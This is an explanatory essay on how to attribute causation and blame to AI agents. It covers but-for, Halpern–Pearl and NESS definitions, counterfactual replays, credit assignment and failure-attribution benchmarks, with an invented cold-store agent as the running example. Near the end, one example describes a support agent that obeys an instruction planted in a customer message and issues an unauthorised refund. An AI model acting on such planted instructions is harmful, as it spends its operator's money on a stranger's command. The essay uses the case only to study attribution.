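We can avoid counting the lorry driver as a cause by leaving the driver out of the model or by ranking situations by how normal they are. Under such a ranking, AC2 can use an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In Halpern's example, a patient in a hospital with 100 doctors stays ill because his own doctor forgets his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it to him, but it is normal for a patient's own doctor to treat him and not for a stranger to step in, so only his own doctor's omission is a cause. By the same reasoning, the agent's silence caused Wednesday's loss, but the driver's silence did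 not.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a different test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it.

On Monday, the warm air outside was not enough to spoil the stock by itself, but it was enough together with the agent's mistake, so the mistake is a cause. The power failure is a cause by the same reasoning. On Tuesday, the midnight power failure would have been enough to spoil sound stock, but the stock had already spoiled, so the power failure is not a cause. On Wednesday, the breakdown and the missing message were enough together but not separately, so both are causes.

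| Night | Event | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agent's mistake | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Monday | Power failure | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Tuesday | Agent's mistake | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Tuesday | Power failure | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Wednesday | Missing message | Cause | Cause | Cause |

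Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that NESS lacks a definition of "sufficient". This matters in the Tuesday case because, if the power is off from midnight until morning, it follows logically that the stock will be spoiled at 6 a.m., so the power failure is sufficient on a loose reading. Wright answers that sufficiency must rest on causal laws whose conditions were all met. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows that structural equations can express such laws, which makes NESS as precise as its rival.

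Beckers also requires that a cause make a difference. In a well-known example, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train reaches its destination. Flipping the switch counts as a cause of the arrival under plain NESS, because it put the train on the track it took to get there. It fails the added condition because the train would have arrived anyway.

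The two approaches can also disagree about contributions of different sizes. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60 kg, when 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, since the fish would have died without B's share. Under NESS, B can also be a cause if "A dumped at least 20 kg" counts as one of the conditions, because B's 60 kg is then needed to make the set sufficient. Halpern acknowledges that the law would usually treat B as a contributor.

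### Six votes to five, and eleven to none

All these definitions sort events into causes and non-causes without grading them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score called the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

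Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5. If any of the six supporters had switched, the candidate would have lost, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters have to switch before one more vote can change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, any six voters together are a cause of the 11–0 win, but no single voter is.

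On Monday, the agent's mistake and the power failure each score 1/2, because the loss depends on either one only if we remove the other. On Tuesday, the mistake scores 1 if we may imagine a power failure that leaves the stock unharmed, as we did when we held A at 0. If we rule that out as unrealistic, we have to remove the power failure, and the score falls to 1/2.

Like PNs, these scores are not shares of the blame, since they add up to six in the 6–5 vote. They are more useful for measuring how much backup a system has. For example, if no component scores above 1/3, the system can survive any two failures at once. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) also mentions evidence that the score roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

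### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted. We list the situations the agent considered possible, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add up the results.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

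Now suppose the cold store's agent turns the cooling down one evening to save electricity. From the information it has looked up, it gives a 90% chance to a cool night on which the stock survives. It gives 8% to a hot night on which the stock spoils only because of the new setting, and 2% to a hot night on which a simultaneous power failure would have spoiled it anyway. The agent's degree of blame for a loss is:

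0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.09

If a forecast that the agent never opened showed that the night was certain to be hot, the last two chances would become 80% and 20%, and the blame would be 0.90.

A lawyer would argue for the second figure, saying that the agent should have checked the forecast. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have assessed blame by what someone knew, what they should have known or what they learned afterwards. They also say that their definitions leave out intentions and the other options available, so a high degree of blame does not establish that the choice was morally wrong.

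### When nobody knows the exact conditions

The Halpern–Pearl definition gives a yes-or-no answer for one setting of the noise, but investigators rarely know that setting completely. Halpern handles this by assigning a probability to each possible setting, checking whether the event is a cause in each, and adding up the probabilities of the settings where it is.

Suppose Tuesday's log doesn't show when the power failed. The investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that it failed at midnight and a 30% chance that it failed at 5 p.m., before the agent's mistake. If it failed at 5 p.m., the agent switched off cooling that had already stopped, and the power failure caused the loss. There is therefore a 70% probability that the agent's mistake was an actual cause, which doesn't mean that it was 70% of the cause.

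PN is the probability that the action passes the but-for test. The probability that a single action was an actual cause can't be lower than PN, but it can be much higher. If the investigator knows that the power failed at midnight, PN for Tuesday's mistake is 0 and the probability that it was an actual cause is 1. Anyone who estimates PN from loss rates alone will count a night like Tuesday as one on which the stock would have been lost anyway.

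The verdicts also depend on assumptions that data can't settle, as the two coin rules showed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) finds the same problem in models of several agents acting under uncertainty.

### When the world itself is chancy

Putting all the chance into the noise assumes there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. If some events are truly random, there may be no such fact. An older approach avoids this problem by defining a cause as an event that raised the probability of its effect. The philosopher Patrick Suppes developed a version of it in 1970. In the simplest version, the agent caused a loss if it was running, the stock spoiled, and spoilage was more likely with the agent running than without it (p1 > p0).

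But an event can cause an outcome even though it made that outcome less likely. Suppose the old compressor has a 50% chance of failing tonight and ruining the stock. The agent switches to a spare with a 10% chance of failing, and the spare fails and ruins the stock. The switch made a loss less likely, yet it helped cause this one, because the spare could fail only if it was running.

A defender of probability-raising can reply that the switch made the spare more likely to fail, and that the spare's failure made a loss more likely. This reply assumes that a cause of a cause is always a cause, which Halpern disputes with a medical example. A patient with a non-fatal illness gets a dose of medicine from one doctor, so the next day's doctor gives him none. Two doses would have killed him. The first dose caused the second doctor to withhold treatment, which kept the patient alive. But the first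 dose didn't keep him alive, because without it he would have had one safe dose a day later.

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets each equation give a set of possible values instead of just one. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) builds a definition of actual cause on such models. An event is an actual cause if, without it, the outcome might have been different in some suitably simplified version of the model. To simplify a model, Beckers deletes a link between variables and treats the missing influence as chance. In Tuesday's case, we can delete the link from A to Y, so stock that survives until midnight may or may not spoil later. Without the agent's mistake, the stock might then have survived, so the mistake is a cause. No permitted simplification makes the power failure a cause.

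The word "might" makes this definition weak for attribution. If the cold store were truly random, the stock could have survived any night under the standard controller, so the agent would be a cause of every loss that followed its action, even if it lost stock less often than the standard controller. Beckers has started to add probabilities to the models but leaves a probabilistic definition of actual cause to future work.

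*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) considers a log that lists what an agent did but not how its surroundings reacted. In the paper's example, a robot sends a message and then moves along a line of four locations. The two in the middle are risky, and entering either may leave the robot vulnerable to interference. The robot ends up vulnerable. The first risky move is certainly a cause, because it either made the robot vulnerable or allowed it to make the second risky move, which then made it vulnerable. The second is only possibly a cause, since the robot may already have been vulnerable. The message and the final move are not causes, however the surroundings reacted.

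Known probabilities let us replace "possibly" with a number. If the robot makes two risky moves, each with an independent 10% chance of making it vulnerable, it ends up vulnerable 19% of the time. In 9% of all cases, the first move does no harm and the second makes the robot vulnerable. So if the robot ends up vulnerable, the chance that the second move was a cause is 9/19, or about 47%.

### Choosing the variables

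People can change the verdict by changing the variables. Suppose the owner's expert describes Monday with a new variable, V, which is 1 if the power failed and the agent had not made its mistake. The expert then writes:

Y = 1 if E = 1 or V = 1

For every combination of E and F, this predicts the same result as the original equation. But V was 0 on Monday, and if we hold it there and change E to 0, the stock survives. The agent's mistake is therefore now an actual cause, and the power failure isn't even part of one. The vendor's expert could do the reverse, making the power failure an actual cause and excluding the agent's mistake.

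Halpern uses the same construction for a forest fire and regards this dependence on the model as an advantage. In his view, the argument should be about whether one model describes the world better than another. That is a good answer when the extra variable is a thermometer reading that someone can check, but it is much weaker for V, which only combines two facts already in the model. Investigators of AI agents could limit the choice of variables by requiring each one to correspond to something that a log or sensor records separately.

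Some critics prefer another kind of model because structural equations don't naturally represent the order of events or gradual change. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes for quantities that keep changing after an action, such as the temperature of a reactor whose cooling has failed. It proves that this definition is equivalent to a modified but-for test that removes the suspected cause along with any actions it pre-empted. The definition suits the cold store, where the stock warms for hours after the agent's mistake.

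Beckers objects more generally that researchers judge definitions by whether they match intuitions about puzzle cases, and those intuitions conflict. He instead bases his definition on the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be learning and communicating how the world works. But his latest definition gives almost the same results as his earlier one, so this new approach settles few practical disputes.

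### Judging what is normal

A definition that uses only the equations cannot always match ordinary judgement. In a standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This rule has the same form as Monday's equation. Most people would call Monday's power failure a cause of the loss, but few would call the antidote a cause of the man's survival. To separate the two cases, we need a judgement about what is normal.

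Halpern concedes that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can defeat almost any causal claim. But he points out that psychologists have found that people treat something as normal if it happens often, is morally right or follows an agreed convention. The law also supplies standards. If a seat belt that meets the legal standard breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash, but if the belt was below standard, they may blame the belt.

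These sources can conflict for a new AI agent. If the agent usually fails to send its message when the compressor breaks down, its silence on Wednesday was normal by frequency but abnormal under a contract that required the message. A vendor could cite the frequency to argue that the silence caused nothing. The contract is the better guide, because otherwise an agent could escape attribution by failing regularly. Even an agreed ranking may not be enough, since Triantafyllou and colleagues found sequences of decisions by several agents in which the verdicts still seemed wrong.

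### The cost of checking

Testing one proposed witness is quick, but the number of possible sets W doubles with each variable added to the model. With 50 variables besides the suspected cause and the outcome, there are about a quadrillion sets. Halpern proved that checking whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. No known method is therefore fast on every large model, and the check is even harder under the 2001 definition.

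Investigators can often avoid the worst case by checking small sets of variables first. Tuesday's witness held only one variable fixed, and 50 variables form only 1,276 sets of two or fewer. This search can prove that an event is a cause, but not that it isn't one, because a larger witness may exist. For logs with unknown reactions, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv avoid listing every history by working backwards from the last action. If the model is the agent's own software, each check may require a new run of the agent, and 1,276 runs could be expensive.

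## Can the event be replayed with the same luck?

To find out whether the agent caused last night's loss, an investigator would ideally run the night again with the same weather, the same deliveries and a different controller. Nobody can do that with the real night, but a structural causal model makes it possible on paper. Pearl divides the calculation into three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the exogenous noise from what happened.
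2. **Action.** Replace the agent with the baseline.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the outcome again, using the noise from the first step.

In the simple model of the cold store, the first step shows only that the heat load was above 95. The standard controller can handle three-fifths of such loads, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.60, the same as the loss rates gave. The first step is the hard one, and an investigator who learns more about the noise can improve on this estimate.

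### One more line in the log

In this invented example, the power also dips on 1% of nights, and on those nights the stock spoils 90% of the time under the agent and 85% under the standard controller. The overall rates are still 5% and 2%. The table shows what we would expect over 10,000 nights if monotonicity holds.

| | Dip nights | Ordinary nights | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nights | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
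| Losses under the agent | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Losses under the standard controller | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| Harmed nights | 5 | 295 | 300 |
| PN | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

If the log shows a dip, the standard controller would very probably have lost the stock too. If it shows no dip, the standard controller would probably have saved it. Dip nights account for 18% of the agent's losses, and weighting the PNs for dip and non-dip nights by their shares of those losses gives the overall PN of 0.60.

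Suppose an insurer attributes a loss to the agent whenever PN is above one half. Without a record of power dips, it would attribute all 500 losses to the agent, although 200 of them would have happened anyway. With the record, it would attribute only the 410 losses on ordinary nights to the agent, and would be wrong about 115 of them. It would clear the agent of the other 90 losses, and would be wrong about five. A cheap meter that records power dips would therefore cut the number of mistakes from 200 to 120.

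The meter also helps if the agent sometimes rescues stock, which violates monotonicity. PN then lies between 0.06 and 0.17 for a dip night and between 0.72 and 1 for an ordinary one, so the insurer would reach the same two verdicts.

A power dip counts as noise only if the agent didn't cause it. If the agent overloaded the supply by starting every compressor at once, holding the dip fixed in the replay would hide part of the agent's effect, just as a storyline study that holds the winds fixed misses any effect of warming on them.

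### The noise behind a random choice

A meter can record a power dip, but many random events leave no trace except their result. As with the two coin rules, different models of the noise can then fit the same data. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
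|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose result 2 occurred. One way to model the noise is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into four stretches, each as long as the probability of its result, and pick a random point on the line. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that part of the line belongs to result 3. But if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to result 4. Both models reproduce every probability in the table.

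The first answer is strange because the alternative action makes result 3 less likely and leaves result 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, the result can change only to one whose probability rises relative to that of the result that occurred.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this assumption. It gives each result j its own random number g_j, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then applies a simple rule:

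chosen result = the j with the largest ln(p_j) + g_j

Here the rule picks each result j with probability p_j. To replay the event, we draw many sets of random numbers that would have produced result 2, swap in the new probabilities and apply the rule again. In the example, result 2 occurs again in about 77% of replays and result 4 in the other 23%.

When there are only two possible results, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model gives the cold store the same PN of 0.60. The model also gives a definite answer when there are more than two possible results, but the data can't confirm that answer. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) argues that stability needs support from knowledge of the subject. Even if doctors know that a treatment never makes a patient worse, stability can still allow a counterfactual in which a patient does worse with it.

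A more cautious approach is to calculate a range across many causal models. With no assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful, and *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that the problem compounds over a run with many steps. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore keeps the stability assumption and adds the condition that seeing a result cannot make it less likely in the replay. It also allows for error in the estimated probabilities.

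One test used runs by a mediocre agent on a simulated grid to calculate a range for what the best policy would have scored with the same luck. The true average was 333. The average range was 183 to 398 with 10,000 runs to learn from, and 241 to 389 with a million. Knowing the probabilities perfectly would still leave a range of 249 to 387. More data wouldn't remove this remaining width, because it comes from uncertainty about the causal model and some caution in the calculation.

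Lally and colleagues also looked for the fewest actions that would have had to change for a run to reach a target score. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number, so an investigator relying on it might blame a single mistake when correcting that mistake would not reliably have been enough. The number also depends on the target. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in more than 60% of replays required two changes.

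Replays can also be wrong because the model of the world is wrong. Oberst and Sontag tested a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records of 1,000 simulated patients, but left the patients' blood sugar out of the model. The policy scored higher than the simulated doctors in both standard off-policy evaluation and the counterfactual replays, although it was worse. The replays were still useful because they identified patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while their blood sugar was dangerously low.

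### Replaying a language model's words

A language model's randomness comes from software that makes a random draw for each token (a word or part of a word), so the operator can save the draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the Gumbel-max rule into two openly available models. The software for these models picks each token by this rule, so the rule is a known fact about them rather than an assumption about hidden noise.

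Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Restarting from the same random seed isn't enough, because the replay begins partway through the text and the draws no longer line up with the same positions. In one example, they took a model's story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magic island and ends up alone, changed her name to Maeve, and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random draws. With the original draws, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story later changed and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 shorter texts, reusing the draws also kept the new version closer to the original than new draws did.

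If nobody saved the random draws, an investigator can infer a plausible set from the text with the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite a student's work as if it had earned a different mark. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives different models the same noise, which would suit an investigation that uses another model as its baseline.

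However, reusing the same noise doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely again, which can make a cautious agent act recklessly in the replay. The paper's method infers whether the agent was being cautious and carries that into the replay instead of the token "2". It needs only samples from the model, but someone has to decide which features of an action matter.

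The result of a replay also depends on how the software applies the same random numbers to both runs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) compares methods for keeping the two runs' token choices matched once their texts differ. If the two lists of token probabilities differ by 18 percentage points in total, the best possible method picks the same token 82% of the time. Simpler methods do so less often, at a rate that depends on how the lists differ. Two investigators could therefore replay the same run with the same random numbers and get different answers, so they should state which method they used.

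### Should the agent get a second draw?

If the baseline is the standard controller, the agent isn't running in the replay, so its random draws don't matter. They do matter if the baseline is the same agent with something changed, such as its instructions, and whether to reuse them then depends on the question being asked. The heat load should stay fixed in either case.

Earlier we imagined an agent that draws poor settings on one night in ten and loses the stock on a night with a heat load of 80. If we redraw its choices and keep the heat load, the stock survives in 90% of replays. The developer can conclude that the loss came from an unlucky draw rather than a habit, and that making the agent more consistent would help. The loss still counts against the agent, since its draws are part of what it did.

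Now suppose the manager gave the agent an ambiguous instruction, and the investigator wants to know whether a clearer one would have saved the stock. If the replay uses new draws, the stock will survive 90% of the time even if the wording makes no difference. Reusing the original draws separates the effect of the wording from the effect of new draws.

### Skill and luck in training

Developers face a similar problem when they train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if a reward follows them, so an agent that gets lucky will learn bad habits. Working out which actions earned the reward is called credit assignment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed doing this by estimating how relevant an action was, given what happened later.

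Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain their version with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because a teammate she has never met, Megan, turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training gives an action credit equal to the result minus the result expected beforehand. If a win counts as 1 and Alice's team had a 50% chance, each of her mistakes gets a credit of 0.5. Mesnard and colleagues also take into account what became known later:

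credit = result − expected result, given the situation and the later information

If a team with Megan in it wins 95% of the time, Alice's credit falls to 0.05. Similarly, if we count a loss of stock as 1, the agent's loss on a dip night exceeds expectations by 0.10 instead of 0.95, so the agent should learn very little from that night. This calculation compares the agent with its own usual results, whereas PN compares it with another controller.

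The later information must not reveal which action the agent took. Megan's skill passes this test because Alice didn't affect it. The temperature inside the cold store at midnight would fail because it depends on what the agent did. Taking it into account would make an agent that had let the store warm up seem merely unlucky to have lost the stock. Mesnard and colleagues train a network to summarise the rest of the run, and penalise that network if another one can predict the action from the summary.

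In a simple choice task, adding random noise to the rewards made ordinary training much worse but had little effect on the new method. With almost no noise, the new method did worse because some information about the action leaked into the summary, so it attributed part of the agent's success to chance. In a harder task, the agent had to pick up a key early and use it to open a door much later, after collecting apples of random value. With standard training, the agent needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. It learned much faster with the new method.

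An investigator can't use these scores unchanged. When Mesnard and colleagues calculate the credit for one action, they treat the agent's later actions as chance. This is sensible for training, but if the agent makes a harmless choice at 6 p.m. and a disastrous one at 9 p.m., someone has to answer for the second, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as bad luck.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replay each run with different sets of actions replaced and average the differences. They tested this on a 100-step task where the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Their method gave fully correct credit to both actions, which none of the well-known methods they compared did. It also learned most reliably when they added noise to the rewards, but several older methods did as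 well or better without the added noise.

### Why exact replays fail

Saving an agent's random draws doesn't guarantee that it will make the same choices again. Computers round each intermediate sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the agent picks.

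The order can change because servers process several customers' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model's calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests and still give a different answer when the same request is processed in another batch. Another customer's request can therefore be part of the noise in the cold store, and only the hosting company could have recorded that request.

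Engineers can remove much of this variation by using software whose results don't depend on the batch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this works when the hardware and software stay the same, but real services often use several types of chip and their own custom code. Shah (2026) found in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed can reproduce a run exactly. For a hosted model, the investigator can copy the steps that came before the change from the log, but has to generate the later ones again.

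Small differences can then grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median pair of runs diverged by the fifth token at the normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then the agent planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, where runs have more points at which they can diverge.

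People add noise that engineers can't save and replay. If the agent had warned the manager at 9 p.m., he might not have seen the message. The log can't show how he would have reacted, because the warning was never sent, and he may not know himself. The investigator can estimate how often managers respond to such messages, but that replaces that particular night's noise with an average.

### If every change redraws the luck

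In the replays used by Li and colleagues, a step keeps its recorded result if the situation and the action are the same as before. If either differs, the computer draws a new result. They point out that any set of probabilities fits a causal model of this kind, and for training it preserves the best policy. For attribution it has a strange consequence. If changing the controller redraws all of the night's noise, the loss under the agent reveals nothing about the standard controller, and PN takes the value that we found earlier by imagining a fresh night:

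PN = 1 − p0 = 0.98

The agent's own loss rate, p1, no longer appears in the formula. PN would still be 0.98 for each loss if the agent lost stock on 2% of nights, the same rate as the standard controller, or even if it halved that rate to 1%.

A but-for test alone is unreliable for rare outcomes when the event can't be replayed with the same luck. A rare outcome needs an unusual combination of circumstances, so almost any change that redraws them will prevent it. The rarer the outcome, the more easily any such change passes the test. If a differently worded status message would have led the agent to act differently and avoid a loss, the wording counts as a but-for cause of the loss, and so does every other small detail that could have changed the agent's course.

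A complete redraw is unrealistic for the cold store, because the weather outside doesn't depend on who runs the cooling. It is more realistic for a long conversation or a negotiation, where one different sentence can change everything that follows. In those cases, an investigator should also replay the event with nothing deliberately changed. In the cold store example, a fresh night under the same agent would save the stock 95% of the time, so most of the 98% save rate under the other controller comes from the redraw and not from the change of controller. Comparing the remaining loss rates of 5% and 2% gives an attributable fraction of 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.60. A but-for test for rare outcomes therefore needs a further condition, such as proof that the action raised the probability of the outcome.

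It also helps to hold fixed whatever the log recorded. If the replay keeps the power dip and redraws everything else, PN for a loss on a dip night is 0.15 instead of 0.98.

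## Which step, agent or person caused the failure?

An AI agent makes many decisions in a single run. In one night, the cold store's agent might read the forecast, choose the settings, check the thermometers and decide whether to wake the manager. Other agents and people may also make decisions. Even if the owner knows that the standard controller would have saved the stock, someone still has to find out which decision went wrong and who or what made it.

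### Asking a language model to read the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the log of the failed run and ask it where the mistake was. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well this works on 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps, and people designed the teams for the other 58, which average 51.6.

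The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent fetched the right table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. Step 16 is decisive, although the error became visible only at the end.

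The best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026). An accuracy of 14.2% is very low, since random guessing would find the right step at least 11% of the time in the shorter runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step.

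Scores have risen a lot since then. Deng and colleagues' method has a model map which steps used which earlier results, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map that a model explores, opening the original log only where necessary. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) cuts the log down to the steps linked to the final result. It also uses a newer model to retest older methods, including RAFFLES, which examines a run in several rounds. Below the early scores, the table shows which method in these studies found the exact step most often for each set of runs. Some other methods named the right agent more often.

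| Runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best early methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, teams built by algorithm | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, teams designed by people | RAFFLES, retested by Luo and colleagues | 62.1% | 36.2% |

Unlike Bakish and colleagues, Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that a leading model with a simple prompt scored 39.3% on the longer runs. But all their scores on these runs are multiples of 1/28, so they probably tested only 28 of the 58. The 39.3% would then be 11 correct answers out of 28, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24%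 to 58%.

The failing step is even harder to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps, and the best method tested found the exact step in 24.1% of them. Models are better at naming the responsible agent. When Luo and colleagues had one model read each of the longer Who&When logs in a single pass, it named the right agent in 60% of runs but the right step in 3%, which could help a company decide which supplier to call but not what to fix.

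Scores also depend heavily on how the failures arose. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failures, each made by exactly repeating the first part of a successful run and then inserting an error. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model found the exact step in 72% of these runs but only 12% of the longer Who&When runs. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make themselves.

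Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, and that models do better when the scoring allows for this. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of Who&When runs, an agent meant to check or coordinate the others stayed silent during the decisive mistake and was not blamed.

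### Guessing what a correction would have done

The definition of a decisive step is counterfactual, but a model that only reads the log can only predict what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a step should restore the run at that point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. Without this experiment, they argue, an investigator cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely tends to accompany it. They would also accept a log-reading method whose developers had checked it against such experiments.

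The definition also assumes that a correction either makes the run succeed or doesn't. In a noisy environment, a correction changes the probability of success. If 60% of reruns would succeed with step 3 corrected and 95% with step 7 corrected, the "earliest" decisive step depends on the success rate we require.

Inserting an error on purpose doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that, from a certain point, the agent would fail in 20% of runs without the error and 80% with it. If the error never prevents a failure, the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75, so a quarter of the failures after the error would have happened anyway. Someone building a benchmark can estimate both failure rates by continuing the run many times from the same point, with and without the error.

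### Redrawing one decision at a time

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, reruns the agent to estimate how much each decision mattered:

1. Choose a decision and restore what the agent could see just before it, including its instructions and all earlier messages.
2. Have the same model make the decision again with a new random draw.
3. Run the agent forward to the end and score the outcome.
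4. Repeat this many times and compare the outcomes with that of the recorded run.
5. Do the same for every other decision, and find the last one whose redrawing still makes a significant difference.

Shah's example is a customer support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the decision sometimes prevents the refund, but redrawing the third step changes little because the agent has already decided. In the log, the third step still looks like the cause because that is when the money left.

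The method looks for the last such step because redrawing one decision also redraws everything after it. Take the cold store's agent that draws poor settings on one night in ten, and suppose that these settings lost the stock on a night with a heat load of 80. The agent had read the forecast, chosen the settings and written a report, and neither the forecast nor the report made any difference. If we keep the heat load fixed, the reruns would give these results:

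| Step redrawn | Later steps also redrawn | Stock lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the forecast | Settings and report | 10% |
| Choosing the settings | Report | 10% |
| Writing the report | None | 100% |

The choice of settings caused the failure, and it is the last step that makes a difference. Reading the forecast seems as important only because redrawing that step gives the agent another chance to choose good settings.

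The rule can also select a step that was only a missed chance of rescue. Suppose the agent checks the thermometers at midnight, with a 20% chance of noticing the warm stock in time, and last night it didn't notice. With 100 reruns, redrawing the check would save the stock about 20 times, so the rule would select the check. With ten reruns, it would save the stock about twice. Shah estimates the margin of error by resampling the results, and about 11% of resamples would contain no rescue, so the effect would not be significant at the 5% level and the rule would select the settings instead. A developer may want to fix both decisions, but the answer shouldn't depend on how many reruns the investigator did.

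Shah tested the method only on synthetic models whose causes were known in advance. In one model, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because real ones are harder to include. An investigator can't, for example, issue a real refund 100 times.

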